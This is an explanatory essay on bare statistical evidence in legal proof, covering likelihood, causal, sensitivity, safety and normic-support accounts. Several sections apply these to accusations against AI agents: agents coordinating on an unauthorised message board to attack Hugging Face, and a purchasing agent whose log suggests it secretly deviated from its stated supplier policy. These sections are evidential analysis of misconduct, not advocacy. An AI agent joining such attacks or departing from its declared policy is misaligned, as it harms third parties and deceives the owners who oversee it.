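Adding details to the examples can remove these difficulties. In the revised rodeo case, there are no tickets and no witness can remember A. In the revised prison case, the guard's attackers all wore the same clothes, no camera recorded their faces, and the prosecutor picked the defendant by lot. There is no better group to compare him with and nothing more for a careful investigator to find. The accuser would have equally little evidence whether or not the defendant was guilty, so the lack of further evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability of guilt is 0.99 again, and most people still do not want to convict. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* concedes that its objection to the bus case does not work against the prison case.

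Some writers suggest that the problem with bare statistics is that the probability of guilt is unstable, because a single witness who cleared the prisoner would greatly reduce it. This explanation fails in the same way. A guarantee that no such witness will appear makes the probability stable, but the statistics seem no better as proof.

The requirement that evidence discriminate works better with these additions, since every prisoner would have been in the yard whether or not he attacked the guard. But this works only if the court treats the fact that 99 prisoners attacked as background information, and that choice still needs a justification.

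In *Legal Probabilism* (2019), Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan defend using probability to analyse evidence and standards of proof. They reply that people might judge bare statistics differently in more realistic cases. They also allow the threshold for proof to vary with how harmful mistakes would be in each case, and think courts should assess a whole claim against all the evidence, which avoids the puzzle about proving two facts separately. Their reply is somewhat persuasive for the prison example. Readers may find it hard to believe that nobody could identify a single attacker. They may also object to convicting one prisoner while 98 equally guilty men go free, but it is less clear that they would object to convicting all 100.

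Wells's results count against this reply as an explanation of what people do. If his mock jurors had doubted the model or wondered about missing evidence, their estimates would probably have been well below the 80 per cent they gave. They may have repeated the number they had read instead of reporting what they believed, but the experiment doesn't show this. Doubts about accuracy can still justify many refusals to rely on statistics in real courts, where no one can guarantee that the model is right.

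### What this means for an accused agent

An accuser who relies only on an agent's membership of a group has a weak case on all these grounds. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among those 1,200, being on the board has a likelihood ratio of 1, because all of them were on it. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents in all, and every attacker used the board, the ratio would be about 59, because only 500 of the 29,300 agents that took no part were on it. Either way, the probability that a given agent on the board joined the attack is 0.58. For an agent picked at random from all 30,000, it is only 0.02, so the accuser would have to explain why the board is the right group to use. She would also have to explain why she had not looked at the agent's own log. If she has access to the log and doesn't present it, one may suspect that it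 would clear the agent.

An accusation based on a whole log starts from a much stronger position. The purchasing agent's log favoured a policy of sending 20 per cent of orders to supplier X over the claimed 10 per cent, with a likelihood ratio of about 1,420. The claimed policy specifies the probability of each action, so nobody has to choose a group of innocent agents to find out how often they would produce such a log. The accuser can write the policy down, and the agent's owner can check the calculation.

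To turn the ratio into a probability of deviation, she needs to know how common deviation is among similar agents, which brings back the reference-class problem. If one agent in 100 deviates, the probability that this one did is 0.93. If one in 10,000 does, it is 0.12. But she can collect more evidence. Another 200 orders with the same share going to X would multiply the ratio by 1,420 again and raise the 0.12 to 0.995. Counting the rodeo crowd a second time would give the organisers no new evidence about A. As the log grows, people who disagree about the prior can come to agree about the agent, whether or not they call the first 200 orders evidence.

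A large likelihood ratio cannot make up for a mistaken model of how the agent made its choices. Suppose the agent had sent 40 of its 200 orders to X. If it chose separately for each order, the likelihood ratio would be about 7,200. If it made one choice for every ten orders, the 40 orders would reflect only four choices out of 20, and the ratio would be 2⁴ × (8/9)¹⁶, or about 2.4. The log can help show which description is correct, because orders placed in batches would go to X in runs of ten. An accuser may also have to allow for several legitimate ways of running the same policy, as the tests on model endpoints do.

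The strength of the evidence also depends on what the accuser left out. A compliant agent sends 38 or more of 200 orders to X only about 9 times in 100,000. But if the accuser searched 100 separate stretches of 200 orders and showed only the worst, the chance of finding at least one such stretch would be nearly 1 per cent, so the agent's owner could reasonably ask to see the whole log.

For an accusation about one order, the likelihood ratio depends on what counts as deviating. The fault forces one decision in nine to X, so the prior odds that it forced a given order are 1 to 8. An order is certain to go to X if the fault forced it and has a 0.1 probability of going there otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The posterior odds are therefore 10 to 8, which gives the earlier probability of 0.56. If the accuser instead considers only orders that went to X and asks which ones the fault forced,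 the odds start at 10 to 8, and the fact that an order went to X has a likelihood ratio of 1.

If the agent has no fault but gives X a 20 per cent chance every time, an order to X is only twice as probable as under the claimed policy, so the ratio is 2. No log can distinguish this agent from the faulty one, so the accuser cannot learn from the log which ratio to use. If someone could re-run the agent with the same random seed and the accuser hasn't asked for this, the gap in her evidence counts against her. But if nobody kept the seed or any other record of how the agent made its choice, there may be no more evidence to find, and the accusation has the same weakness as the case against A.

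## Causation, sensitivity and safety

The accident caused the witness's report but not the fleet sizes, which is one reason to treat them differently. Thomson builds her account of individualised evidence on this idea. She suspects that people who ask for such evidence want something with the right causal connection to the alleged fact.

In her example, a taxi weaves across the road and forces Mrs Smith into a parked car. Suppose a witness says that the taxi looked red. If it was red, that would explain why it looked red to him. Or suppose Red Cab gave a party for its drivers that evening that turned into a drunken brawl. That would explain why one of its taxis caused an accident. Or suppose a red taxi hit a parked car four blocks further on, and its driver seemed drunk. His drunkenness would be a common cause of both crashes. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has none of these causal connections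 with the accident.

Thomson counts Mrs Smith's testimony as individualised evidence that a taxi caused the accident, but not that a red taxi did. Mrs Smith says that she saw a taxi coming at her, and the fact that it was a taxi would explain why she believes this. The fact that it was a red taxi would also explain her belief, as would the fact that it was a taxi in which a Presbyterian minister had once ridden. But Thomson excludes the colour and the minister because neither makes a vehicle look more like a taxi.

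Such evidence can be weak, so its value can't come from making a conclusion highly probable. Thomson thinks it comes from something like a guarantee. In one case, Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, concludes that Bert will lose, and is right. The probability was 0.95, but nobody would say that Alfred knew Bert would lose. In another, Alice believes that Bertha will lose a lottery, and her reason is that the ticket seller tore up Bertha's stub before the draw. Tearing up the stub also causes Bertha to lose, so Alice isn't right by luck.

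A guarantee in this sense does not require certainty. If you put chicken in the refrigerator this morning, Thomson would normally let you say you know it is there, even though burglars might have eaten it. But the more your listener stands to lose if you are wrong, the surer you need to be that you have a guarantee. Jurors impose liability through their verdict, so a mistake can seriously harm the defendant. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise her view as the claim that individualised evidence gives some sort of guarantee against verdicts that are correct only by luck.

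Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) object in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* that Thomson relies on a causal theory of knowledge, which they say almost everyone now rejects. One could still accept her description of the evidence people want without accepting a causal theory of knowledge in general. The more serious problem is that some bare statistics are causally connected to the accused.

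### When the accused is part of the count

If one of the 99 attackers in the prison yard had refrained and the others had still attacked, the count would have been 98. His attack is therefore one of the causes of the figure that the prosecutor uses against him, so the figure starts to look like individualised evidence by Thomson's test. The bus case doesn't raise this problem, because an accident has no effect on who owns the buses.

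Blome-Tillmann (2015), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, discusses the same difficulty using the example of a rodeo where 700 of the 1,000 spectators climbed the fence. If one of them had paid, the count would have been 699. One possible answer is to consider whether the verdict would have changed, rather than the count. A court that relied on the statistics would still have found against that spectator with a count of 699, just as it would have convicted the prisoner with a count of 98.

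This answer fails for Cohen's original numbers. His example has 501 gatecrashers, so if A was one of them and had paid instead, there would have been 500. The probability against A would have been exactly 0.5, and the civil standard requires more than that, so a court that followed the statistics would have found for A. His paying would have changed the verdict, yet the case against him seems no better than it would be with 700 gatecrashers.

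Another way to imagine A innocent is to suppose that he paid and that someone who actually paid climbed the fence instead. The count stays at 501, and the court still finds against A. This fits the court's position better, since the court knows the count and wants to know whether A paid. But it assumes that the count should stay the same when we imagine A innocent, which Thomson's account doesn't require.

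Blome-Tillmann also describes a case in which the accused causes nearly the whole statistic. Hannah climbs the fence, other people copy her, and eventually only 300 of the 1,000 spectators have paid. The organisers pick Hannah at random and sue her. Her act brought about the figure, so under Thomson's test it seems to be individualised evidence against her. Intuitively, though, it is no better than the evidence against any other spectator.

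He also objects that, on Thomson's account, there could be no individualised evidence against an innocent person, because guilt that doesn't exist can't cause anything. This objection applies to his summary of her view, which requires guilt to have caused the evidence. Thomson herself asks what the alleged fact would explain if it were true, and she says individualised evidence can point to something false. She has no comparable answer to the case of Hannah.

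### Sensitivity

Enoch and his co-authors ask what would have happened if the accusation had been false. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Philosophers usually assess such claims by considering possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. They consider the worlds where the belief is false that are otherwise most similar to the actual world, and ask whether the person still holds the belief there.

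Their main illustration is a pair of lotteries. In one, your ticket had a one in a million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You can be extremely confident that you lost, but most people would say you don't know it. In the other, your chance was one in 1,000, but today's newspaper prints winning numbers that aren't yours. Allowing for misprints, the probability that you won is again one in a million. In this case, most people would say you know that you lost.

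The probabilities are the same, so something else must explain the difference. If you had won the first lottery, you would still have believed that you had lost, because the odds would have been just as long. If you had won the second, the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers. On the example's figures, it would have failed to do so only about once in 1,000 times.

The bus cases work the same way. If a red bus had hit the pedestrian, the Blue Bus Company would have owned the same number of buses, and a court relying on the fleet figures would still have found against it. The witness would probably have said that the bus was red, but Enoch and colleagues give her a reliability of only 70 per cent, so she would have called a red bus blue three times in ten. They don't say how high a probability counts as "most probably".

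Sensitivity also helps explain why courts are more willing to rely on DNA matches. If the defendant had not been at the scene, the police would very probably not have found matching DNA there. Puckett's match was sensitive, but on the assumptions used earlier, the probability that he was the source was only 0.4. Sensitivity therefore can't replace a probability threshold, though a court could require both.

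The tyre tracks in Wells's experiment are harder to explain. They were as sensitive as the reliable witness's report, and the bus that hit the dog caused them, so they should meet Thomson's causal requirement. Most mock jurors were still not persuaded by them. Enoch and colleagues claim only that sensitivity explains the central cases, and that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one when other things are equal. They defend the law's distrust of statistics by appealing to incentives, since they don't think the law should value knowledge for its own sake.

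### What stays the same when the accused is innocent

In an example of Blome-Tillmann's, Sarah is on her way to the pub to watch a match when she sees people climbing into the stadium and joins them. A security camera photographs her inside, and 70 per cent of the spectators turn out to be gatecrashers. A finding against Sarah is sensitive, because if she hadn't gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. But the evidence is the same bare statistic as before, so it is hard to see why her plan to go to the pub should make it any better.

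Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, say that we have to decide what stays the same when we imagine that the accused is innocent. In their example of a rare crime, if the defendant hadn't committed it, probably nobody would have, and there would have been no trial or conviction. A conviction on bare statistics would then be sensitive for rare crimes and insensitive for common ones, although the statistics seem equally suspect in both. Enoch and Spectre therefore suppose that the crime and the trial still take place, and ask whether the court would have acquitted an innocent defendant. If Sarah had paid and still been on trial, the court would have found against her.

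Enoch and Spectre say that the answer in a case like Hannah's depends on what the court knows. If it knows that the other gatecrashers were following her, the number of gatecrashers is direct evidence about what she did. If it doesn't, it should treat that number as fixed. The same rule deals with Cohen's 501 gatecrashers, because the number then stays at 501 when the court imagines that A paid.

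These choices seem reasonable, but Enoch and Spectre admit that they don't follow from the definition of sensitivity. They choose what to keep fixed partly so that the test will give the expected answers, and partly because a juror only needs to know what to do once there is a trial. If they kept the evidence fixed too, the witness would have said "blue" whatever the colour of the bus, and no evidence would ever be sensitive. So they have to separate the evidence from its setting. The likelihood account needed a similar distinction between evidence and background information.

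Blome-Tillmann also objects that if proof required sensitivity, no wrongful verdict could ever have met the standard of proof. On the usual reading, a false belief can't be sensitive, because the most similar world in which it is false is the actual one, where the person does believe it. But some wrongful verdicts surely have met the standard, since a court can do everything right and still be misled by strong evidence.

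A probabilistic reading of sensitivity avoids this. Suppose that a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time calls a red bus blue. Given a red bus, she would still most probably have said "red", so her report can be sensitive even though it is wrong, much as a test with a low false-alarm rate can still give a false alarm. Enoch and Spectre say that sensitivity implies truth, so they may not accept this reading. But it suits a court better, because a court has to assess the evidence before it knows whether the accusation is true.

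Blome-Tillmann's remaining puzzle concerns the claim that John gatecrashed in the actual world. If he did, that claim is true in every possible world, so a court's belief in it passes the sensitivity test automatically, even if the court relies on bare statistics. One could exclude beliefs that pass automatically, but then a court could never treat a mathematical fact as proved by an expert's testimony. The puzzle suggests that sensitivity needs a more careful definition, but it does little to show whether the statistics are good evidence, because the evidence is the same whether or not the charge includes the words "in the actual world".

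### Safety

A belief is safe if you could not easily have held it and been wrong. If you read the time from a clock that could easily have been wrong, your belief about the time is unsafe, even if the clock happens to be right. Safety depends only on possibilities close to what actually happened, whereas sensitivity depends on whether you would still have held the belief if it had been false, however remote that possibility is.

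Michael Pardo argued in 2018 that safety fits the law better than sensitivity, using an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. You drop a bag of rubbish down a chute and believe it has reached the basement. You would still believe this if the bag had caught on something, so your belief is insensitive. But bags hardly ever catch, and most people would say you know where the bag is.

Enoch and Spectre quote two legal examples in which Pardo thinks good evidence is insensitive. In one, a video shows a man dropping a container of toxic waste into a drain that leads to a lake, but there is a very small chance that the container caught on a hook in the pipe. In the other, it is a crime to possess 500 grams of a drug. A chemist testifies that the defendant had more than a kilogram, but her method overestimates weights by up to a gram. Pardo takes the most similar innocent possibility to be one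 where the defendant had just under 500 grams and the chemist still reported that he was over the limit.

Enoch and Spectre accept that sensitivity doesn't matter in every case. They compare their view to the claim that smoking causes cancer, which one healthy smoker doesn't refute. They also deny that the drug evidence has to be insensitive, because if the defendant had been under the legal limit, he wouldn't necessarily have been just under it. If dealers sell the drug in packets of 200 grams, he might have had 400 grams, and the chemist would have cleared him. Likewise, the man at the drain might have got rid of the waste somewhere else, and there would have been no such video.

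Enoch and Spectre add that if someone filled in the details so that the evidence really was insensitive, it would no longer seem beyond criticism. That is hard to believe in the drug case, because a measurement of more than a kilogram, accurate to within a gram, seems ample proof that the defendant had over 500 grams, whatever he would have carried otherwise. Pardo's example therefore succeeds against anyone who makes sensitivity a strict requirement, but Enoch and Spectre don't.

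Pardo also objected that sensitivity doesn't track reliability. Enoch and Spectre agree, since bare statistics can be very reliable and still seem suspect. They reply that if reliability is what matters, courts could require it. In defence of sensitivity, they describe a juror who is dogmatically certain that the defendant is guilty. His belief is safe if the defendant's innocence is a remote enough possibility, but something is still wrong with it, because he would have voted to convict an innocent defendant too.

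To show that safety favours the witness over the fleet figures, Pardo imagined ten accidents that red buses caused. Relying on the fleet figures would produce ten wrong findings against the Blue Bus Company, while relying on a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time would produce about three. Enoch and Spectre point out that ten accidents caused by blue buses would give the opposite result. If accidents happen in proportion to the fleets, the totals are equal:

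| Accidents | Errors using the fleet figures | Errors using the witness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 caused by red buses | 10 | 3 |
| 10 caused by blue buses | 0 | 3 |
| 70 caused by blue buses and 30 by red | 30 | 30 |

Pardo looks only at accidents that red buses caused. This in effect tests sensitivity, which depends on what would have happened if the accusation had been false. The safety of a finding based on the fleet figures depends instead on how easily a red bus could have caused the accident. If the red company has much stricter safety rules, that may be only a remote possibility, and the finding may be safe. Yet the fleet figures would still seem suspect. The witness could easily have been wrong, so a finding based on her report may be unsafe.

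Safety also has trouble with lotteries. Suppose a company employs a million telephone operators, one of whom is a liar, and an honest one answers your question. You could have reached the liar as easily as any other operator. If a safe belief has to be true in every nearby possibility, you don't know what the operator told you. If it only has to be true in most of them, your belief that you lost a large lottery and the belief that a randomly chosen prisoner attacked the guard are also safe. Sosa accepts that people may know from the odds alone that they have lost a lottery, but someone who takes his view can't use safety to explain what is wrong with bare statistics.

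Enoch and Spectre also use the rubbish chute to show that safety and probability can conflict. Suppose each bag has a 0.999 chance of reaching the basement and, for each bag, you count as knowing that it arrived. After 1,000 bags, you could combine these beliefs and conclude that every bag had arrived, but the probability of that is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If such conclusions are not to count as safe, safety has to depend on how many nearby possibilities make a belief false, and then it is hard to deny that lottery beliefs are safe.

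### The whole log

A group accusation against an AI agent fails the sensitivity test in the same way as the case against the prisoner. If one of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had refrained, the probability for each agent on the message board would have fallen only from 0.583 to 0.5825, and an accuser who relied on that probability would still have accused the agent that refrained. The accusation might pass the test for an agent whose messages persuaded the others to join, because that agent would be in Hannah's position.

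By contrast, if the purchasing agent switched to a rule that sends 20 per cent of its orders to supplier X, the switch would explain why 38 of the 200 orders in its log went there. Thomson would probably call the log individualised evidence, since she says the same of hiring figures when an employer's intention to discriminate would explain them.

Whether the accusation is sensitive depends on what the log would have contained if the agent had complied with its policy, with the same 200 orders to place and the same person checking them. The agent would probably have sent about 20 orders to X, but because the policy is random, it could have sent 38 while complying. Whether the log would have been different therefore depends on whether "would have" allows rare exceptions.

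If it allows none, the accusation isn't sensitive. One might argue that the most similar world in which the agent complied is one where it made the same 200 choices, because the log and everything that followed from it would be unchanged. Then no log could be sensitive evidence against an agent whose policy gives every action some chance. The newspaper wouldn't be sensitive evidence either, since one can imagine that you won the lottery and the newspaper misprinted the numbers. Enoch and colleagues added the words "most probably" to avoid this problem, and they point out that a less probable world isn't always a less similar one.

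With those words included, the log does well. An accuser who flags any agent with 31 or more orders to X would clear a compliant agent about 99 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 35 would increase that to about 99.9 per cent, roughly matching the newspaper. With either threshold, the log is far more sensitive than the testimony of a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time.

A few compliant agents will still send 38 or more orders to X. If sensitivity implies truth, the evidence against these agents is insensitive, even though their logs may be identical to those of agents that deviated. An accuser couldn't use that version of the test, because she would first need to know which agents had complied. She can use the probabilistic version, but must accept that sensitive evidence will sometimes count against an innocent agent.

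Passing the test also doesn't make the accusation probable, since its probability depends on how common deviation is. Sensitive evidence can also be weak. If agents chose a supplier once for every ten orders, the rule of 31 orders would wrongly flag about 13 per cent of compliant agents, which is a lower error rate than the witness's 20 per cent, but a log with 40 orders to X would be only weak evidence of deviation.

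If a safe finding has to be true in every nearby possibility, a random policy again makes the accusation unsafe. If it only has to be true in the great majority of them, the accusation's safety depends on how many agents with such logs complied, so the frequency of deviation matters again. When one agent in 1,000 deviates, a log like this one comes from a deviating agent only 59 per cent of the time, so the accuser could easily be wrong. Another 200 orders with the same share going to X would raise the figure to 99.95 per cent.

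### One order

Thomson's account has the awkward implication that the log is individualised evidence against a single order to X. In her hiring case, the intention to discriminate explains both the make-up of the workforce and, if the allegation is true, the rejection of this particular applicant. In the purchasing example, a fault that sends one decision in nine to X explains both the excess of orders there and, if the allegation is true, this particular order. But the fault forced only about 21 of the 38 orders to X, and an employer that discriminates may likewise have turned down some applicants for other reasons. The causal connection exists in both cases but doesn't provide the guarantee that Thomson wanted.

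The result of the sensitivity test depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine that the fault didn't force this order. The figure of 5/9 is the share of orders to X that the fault forced, so an accuser who relies on it takes as given that the order went to X. If the policy had chosen X instead, the log would contain the same order and she would have made the same accusation. The accusation fails the test for the same reason as the case against the prisoner.

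But suppose we hold fixed only the decision, and not its result. Without the fault, the policy would have sent the order to another supplier 90 per cent of the time, and the accuser would have had no reason to suspect it. The accusation is then fairly sensitive. The case is like Sarah's, who would probably have been somewhere else if she had been innocent. Anyone who thinks that Sarah's plans to go to the pub don't improve the evidence against her should think the same about the policy's 90 per cent chance of choosing another supplier, and so should hold the order's destination fixed too.

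This table compares the examples by the chance that the accuser, or the ticket holder, would have reached the same conclusion if it had been false:

| Evidence | Chance of the same conclusion |
|---|---|
| Fleet figures, or the odds in a lottery | 1 |
| One order, if it still goes to X | 1 |
| Witness who is right 80 per cent of the time | 0.2 |
| One order, if the policy chooses again | 0.1 |
| Whole log, flagged at 31 or more orders to X | 0.01 |
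| Newspaper report of the lottery | 0.001 |
| Whole log, flagged at 35 or more orders to X | 0.0008 |

The only way to exclude the single order is to keep its destination fixed. Changing what counts as "most probably" wouldn't help, because any cut-off that accepts the witness, at 0.2, also accepts the order, at 0.1.

That causes a problem when the policy gives X one order in 1,000. An order to X then looks like good evidence, since the probability that the fault forced it is 0.99. If its destination stays fixed, it fails the test as completely as the ordinary order did. A defender of sensitivity could accept this and treat the case like the prison yard case. If the policy chooses the destination again, the rare order passes as easily as the newspaper report, but the ordinary order passes too. A sensitivity test can't accept the witness and the rare order while rejecting the ordinary one,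 unless something besides the probabilities justifies keeping the destination fixed for the ordinary order but not for the rare one.

Safety distinguishes the two orders more easily, at least if a safe finding can be false in a few nearby possibilities. An accusation against an ordinary order to X is wrong four times in nine, so it could very easily have been false. An accusation against the rare order is wrong about once in 100 times. But if that error rate is low enough to make the accusation safe, the case against the prisoner is safe too, because the prisoner's probability of guilt is also 0.99.

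## Normic support, or whether an error would call for an explanation

The accusation against the prisoner and the one against the rare order to X are equally likely to be wrong, so a test that only counts errors treats them alike. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), argues that the kind of error matters too. If a witness says that a blue bus hit the pedestrian and she is wrong, there must be some explanation for her false testimony, such as bad light or a wish to damage the company. If the court has only the fleet figures and the bus was red, the error needs no further explanation, because some of the buses on the route are red and one of them was there.

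Smith calls the support that the witness provides normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if it would be less normal, in the sense of requiring more explanation, for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. He proposes that a court should find against someone only if the evidence as a whole normically supports the finding.

He doesn't think normic support is enough for proof, and he allows courts to keep a probability threshold as well. Evidence can give a claim normic support and still leave it improbable. For example, if ten independent things could each mislead a witness with probability 0.1, the chance that none of them does is only about 0.35, although any mistake she makes will have an explanation.

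### Normal and frequent

An outcome is "normal" in this sense if it needs no special explanation, even if it is rare. If ticket 72 wins a lottery with 100 tickets, nobody needs a special explanation, since some ticket had to win. But if you see what looks like a sheep in a meadow and there is no sheep, something must explain the error. Perhaps you are looking at a dog in disguise. Smith's example from criminal law is like the lottery. Looters carry 99 televisions out of a shop, one customer carries out a television he has paid for, and the police catch Joe with a television. Joe could be the customer, and that would need no special explanation.

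Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, add that normality can't depend on what a particular judge finds normal. Otherwise a judge who expected women to lie could deny that a woman's testimony had any normic support. They ask instead whether it would be appropriate to demand an explanation for an error.

A court can apply this test without knowing whether the accusation is true. If a witness secretly hated the bus company and would have blamed it whatever she saw, her testimony is insensitive, but the court cannot know this. Her testimony still has normic support, because her grudge would explain the error if she were wrong. It loses that support if she admits under cross-examination that she often hallucinates colours, since a mistake would then need no further explanation.

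The account also explains why Wells's mock jurors trusted the official's belief more than the tyre tracks alone, which was a problem for the likelihood, causal and sensitivity accounts. If the official's belief is mistaken, something must have gone wrong with his technique, whereas a grey bus could have left the tracks just by being one of the grey buses with those tyres.

Smith also thinks that the Hertz logo gave normic support to the Kaminskys' claim, and that the 90 per cent figure did not weaken that support. This is less convincing, because everyone in the case knew that some trucks with that logo belonged to others. It would hardly have required a special explanation if this truck had been one of them.

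### Cold hits and other matches

DNA evidence is a harder case for Smith. If a cold hit points to an innocent man, there may be an explanation, such as a contaminated sample or an attempt to frame him. But he may also just happen to share the culprit's profile, which would need no further explanation. Smith concludes that a cold hit alone doesn't normically support guilt, however small the random match probability. It could still help to prove guilt alongside other evidence, such as a lie the suspect told about where he had been.

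Some courts disagree. Di Bello's *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* describes *State v. Toomes* (2005), in which a Tennessee appeal court upheld a conviction that depended on a cold hit. The chance of a coincidental match was between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 185 billion. Di Bello also argues that Smith's reasoning would rule out much more than DNA evidence. Nobody has shown scientifically that fingerprints are unique, so an innocent person's print could match by coincidence. An eyewitness could pick out an innocent man because he happens to look like the culprit. If the mere possibility of coincidence removes normic support, hardly any evidence of identity could support a conviction.

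Smith replies in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof* by distinguishing active from passive doubts. An active doubt needs a story to make sense of it, such as that someone planted the stolen goods in the defendant's bag. A passive doubt needs no such story, and Smith holds that every passive doubt is reasonable. He accepts that cold-hit fingerprint matches leave room for passive doubt. In 2004, FBI experts matched a print from the Madrid bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, who spent two weeks in detention before the Spanish police found another suspect whose prints matched.

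Smith doesn't treat all eyewitnesses alike. If a bystander remembers only a slim man with shoulder-length brown hair and a thin moustache, many men might fit her description, so it doesn't normically support any one man's guilt. On this view, the case against the Collinses would have failed even with sound figures. But if the witness is the defendant's sister, who was having dinner with him when he hit another diner, she can't have mistaken him for someone else by pure chance.

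Most disputed identifications fall between these two. A stranger says she recognises the defendant but can't say how. Smith thinks her testimony has normic support, because if she is wrong, she lied, something interfered with her perception or memory, or she relied on inadequate evidence. Oddly, this means her testimony loses its normic support if cross-examination reveals that she relied on features that one man in a billion shares, but keeps that support if nobody finds out what she relied on.

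Di Bello ran into a similar problem when he tried to repair the account by making normic support relative to what cross-examination has revealed so far. Before anyone has checked a DNA match, the defendant's innocence would call for an explanation. Once the laboratory has ruled out everything except coincidence, innocence would no longer call for one, so checking the evidence would remove its normic support. To avoid this, Di Bello counts coincidence as an explanation. "The real culprit has the same profile" adds information to "the defendant is innocent", whereas "it just happened to be a red bus" adds nothing to "the bus was red".

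Smith left open why courts might care about normic support, and this version suggests a reason. A defendant can challenge a witness or a DNA match by investigating what might explain a mistake. The fleet figures give the bus company no such explanations to investigate, so it can only look for separate evidence in its favour.

Smith mentions another way to accept DNA matches, though he prefers his original account. Evidence gives an accusation approximate normic support if, supposing the accusation were false, there would very probably be a special explanation. On the figures used earlier for Puckett's case, an innocent man's match is about 110 times as likely to result from a laboratory mistake as from coincidence, so the match gives approximate normic support. The prison yard statistics still give no such support, because an innocent prisoner would simply be the one who didn't attack.

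But a better laboratory would provide worse evidence by this measure. If the laboratory never made mistakes, every false match would be a coincidence, so a match would lose its approximate normic support even though it had become more reliable.

### Luis at the bullfight

The objections so far have been that normic support excludes too much. In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann argues that it also lets in some bare statistics. In one example, climate change threatens 98 per cent of insects but not the bark beetle, and that exception calls for an explanation. If an insect picked at random turned out to be unthreatened, no explanation would be needed. Blome-Tillmann suspects that Smith's examples work only because they involve random picking.

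In his counterexample, a thousand people watch a bullfight, and only 300 have paid. Leaflets in the arena say that activists against bullfighting organised the gatecrashing. There were no tickets, but photographs show Luis in the seats. The bullfight's organisers sue him because he is a 22-year-old political science student. Their statistics show that 86 per cent of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83 per cent of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities.

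Luis's presence makes sense if he climbed the fence to protest, but if he paid, one wonders why he came. Perhaps his sister was performing, or he was writing a paper on bullfighting. So it seems to need more explanation if he paid than if he gatecrashed, and the statistics give normic support to the claim that he gatecrashed. They also make that claim more probable than not, but it still seems wrong to find against him.

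Blome-Tillmann considers a different definition, which would require Luis's gatecrashing to explain the evidence. It fails that test because it doesn't explain why young people dislike bullfighting. But the same requirement would exclude the testimony of a police officer who saw a man climb the fence at the rodeo, because the man's climbing doesn't explain why the organisers issued no tickets. If the accusation has to explain only part of the evidence, or explain it better than innocence does, the statistics count against Hannah, the gatecrasher whom all the others copied.

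Smith could answer that Luis's presence has some explanation whether or not he paid, and that the explanation is just harder to guess if he did. Silva, in *Legal Standards of Proof*, takes this reply seriously but thinks a more detailed case avoids it. In Silva's case, Luis belongs to the Jones family, who have sent someone to protest at almost every bullfight for 15 years. Security staff know all their faces and nearly always turn them away, and the family member then nearly always climbs in. Luis has never been seen at a bullfight before this one. Nine months later, the organisers find photographs of him in the seats, and the guards can't remember whether they stopped him.

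If Luis paid, there must be some explanation of how he got past the guards, such as a disguise or a fight that distracted them. Silva therefore accepts that statistics can give normic support, but says that proof needs normic support that comes from knowing about a goal-directed disposition. This is a tendency that is part of the proper working of a person or thing, or that results from such a tendency. A heart, for example, has a goal-directed disposition to pump blood. Silva's mother has one to lock her car, because she regularly chooses to lock it and properly functioning agents do what they choose. If she left it unlocked one day, there would be a reason, such as being in a hurry.

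Silva argues that the organisers know a lot about the Jones family but not whether Luis himself has a goal-directed disposition to gatecrash. The police officer's testimony passes the test because people have a goal-directed disposition to see correctly what is in front of them. The prison yard figures fail it because they contain no information about the individual prisoner's character.

The repair gets these cases right, but it makes a person's record very strong evidence. If two customers were in a shop when a watch disappeared, and one is a serial thief, his record gives the support Silva requires. Silva relies on the rules against character evidence to keep that record out of court. His reason for sparing Luis is also partly moral, because he assumes that courts shouldn't hold people liable because of their families. That would be a reason to spare Luis even if the evidence against him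 were as good as any other.

### Risk scores and DNA software

Schmidt and colleagues apply Smith's original account to evidence that software produces. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because a program called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend. The program compares a convict's record and interview answers with data on similar people. Loomis argued that the judge's use of the score violated his right to an individualised sentence. The state's supreme court conceded that the score didn't predict what Loomis himself would do, but upheld the sentence because the judge had other information about him.

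Schmidt and her colleagues think the score was bare statistical evidence. If a convict with a high score never reoffends, he may just be one of the many people with such scores who don't. They contrast the score with a mother's testimony that for years her son has been taking harder drugs, getting into more trouble and becoming less reliable. If he suddenly stopped offending, one would expect an explanation, perhaps a new relationship or a religious conversion.

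The contrast is less sharp than it looks. COMPAS also uses facts about the individual, including his own answers about his work and social life. And the mother's warning is persuasive partly because people who have been getting worse for years tend to keep getting worse. Schmidt and her colleagues accept that individualised predictions may rely on correlations too, provided the evidence makes reoffending the normal outcome. But people may disagree about what is normal as much as they do about Luis.

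They reach a different conclusion about *People v. Chubbs*. In their account, a court convicted Martell Chubbs of murder because the program TrueAllele calculated a very high probability that he was the source of DNA from the crime scene. They hold that such a calculation can sometimes be individualised evidence even after a cold hit, and that Smith's own account allows this. This requires an innocent person's match to call for an explanation, which Di Bello accepts and Smith denies. A smaller match probability doesn't settle the disagreement, because a coincidence can be extremely rare even when nothing has gone wrong.

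### Ninety-two heads

Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* opens with two men betting on coins that land heads 92 times in a row. Guildenstern proposes several unsettling explanations, then decides that each coin was as likely to land heads as tails and that none of the throws should surprise him. *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* (Smith, 2017) argues that Guildenstern is right.

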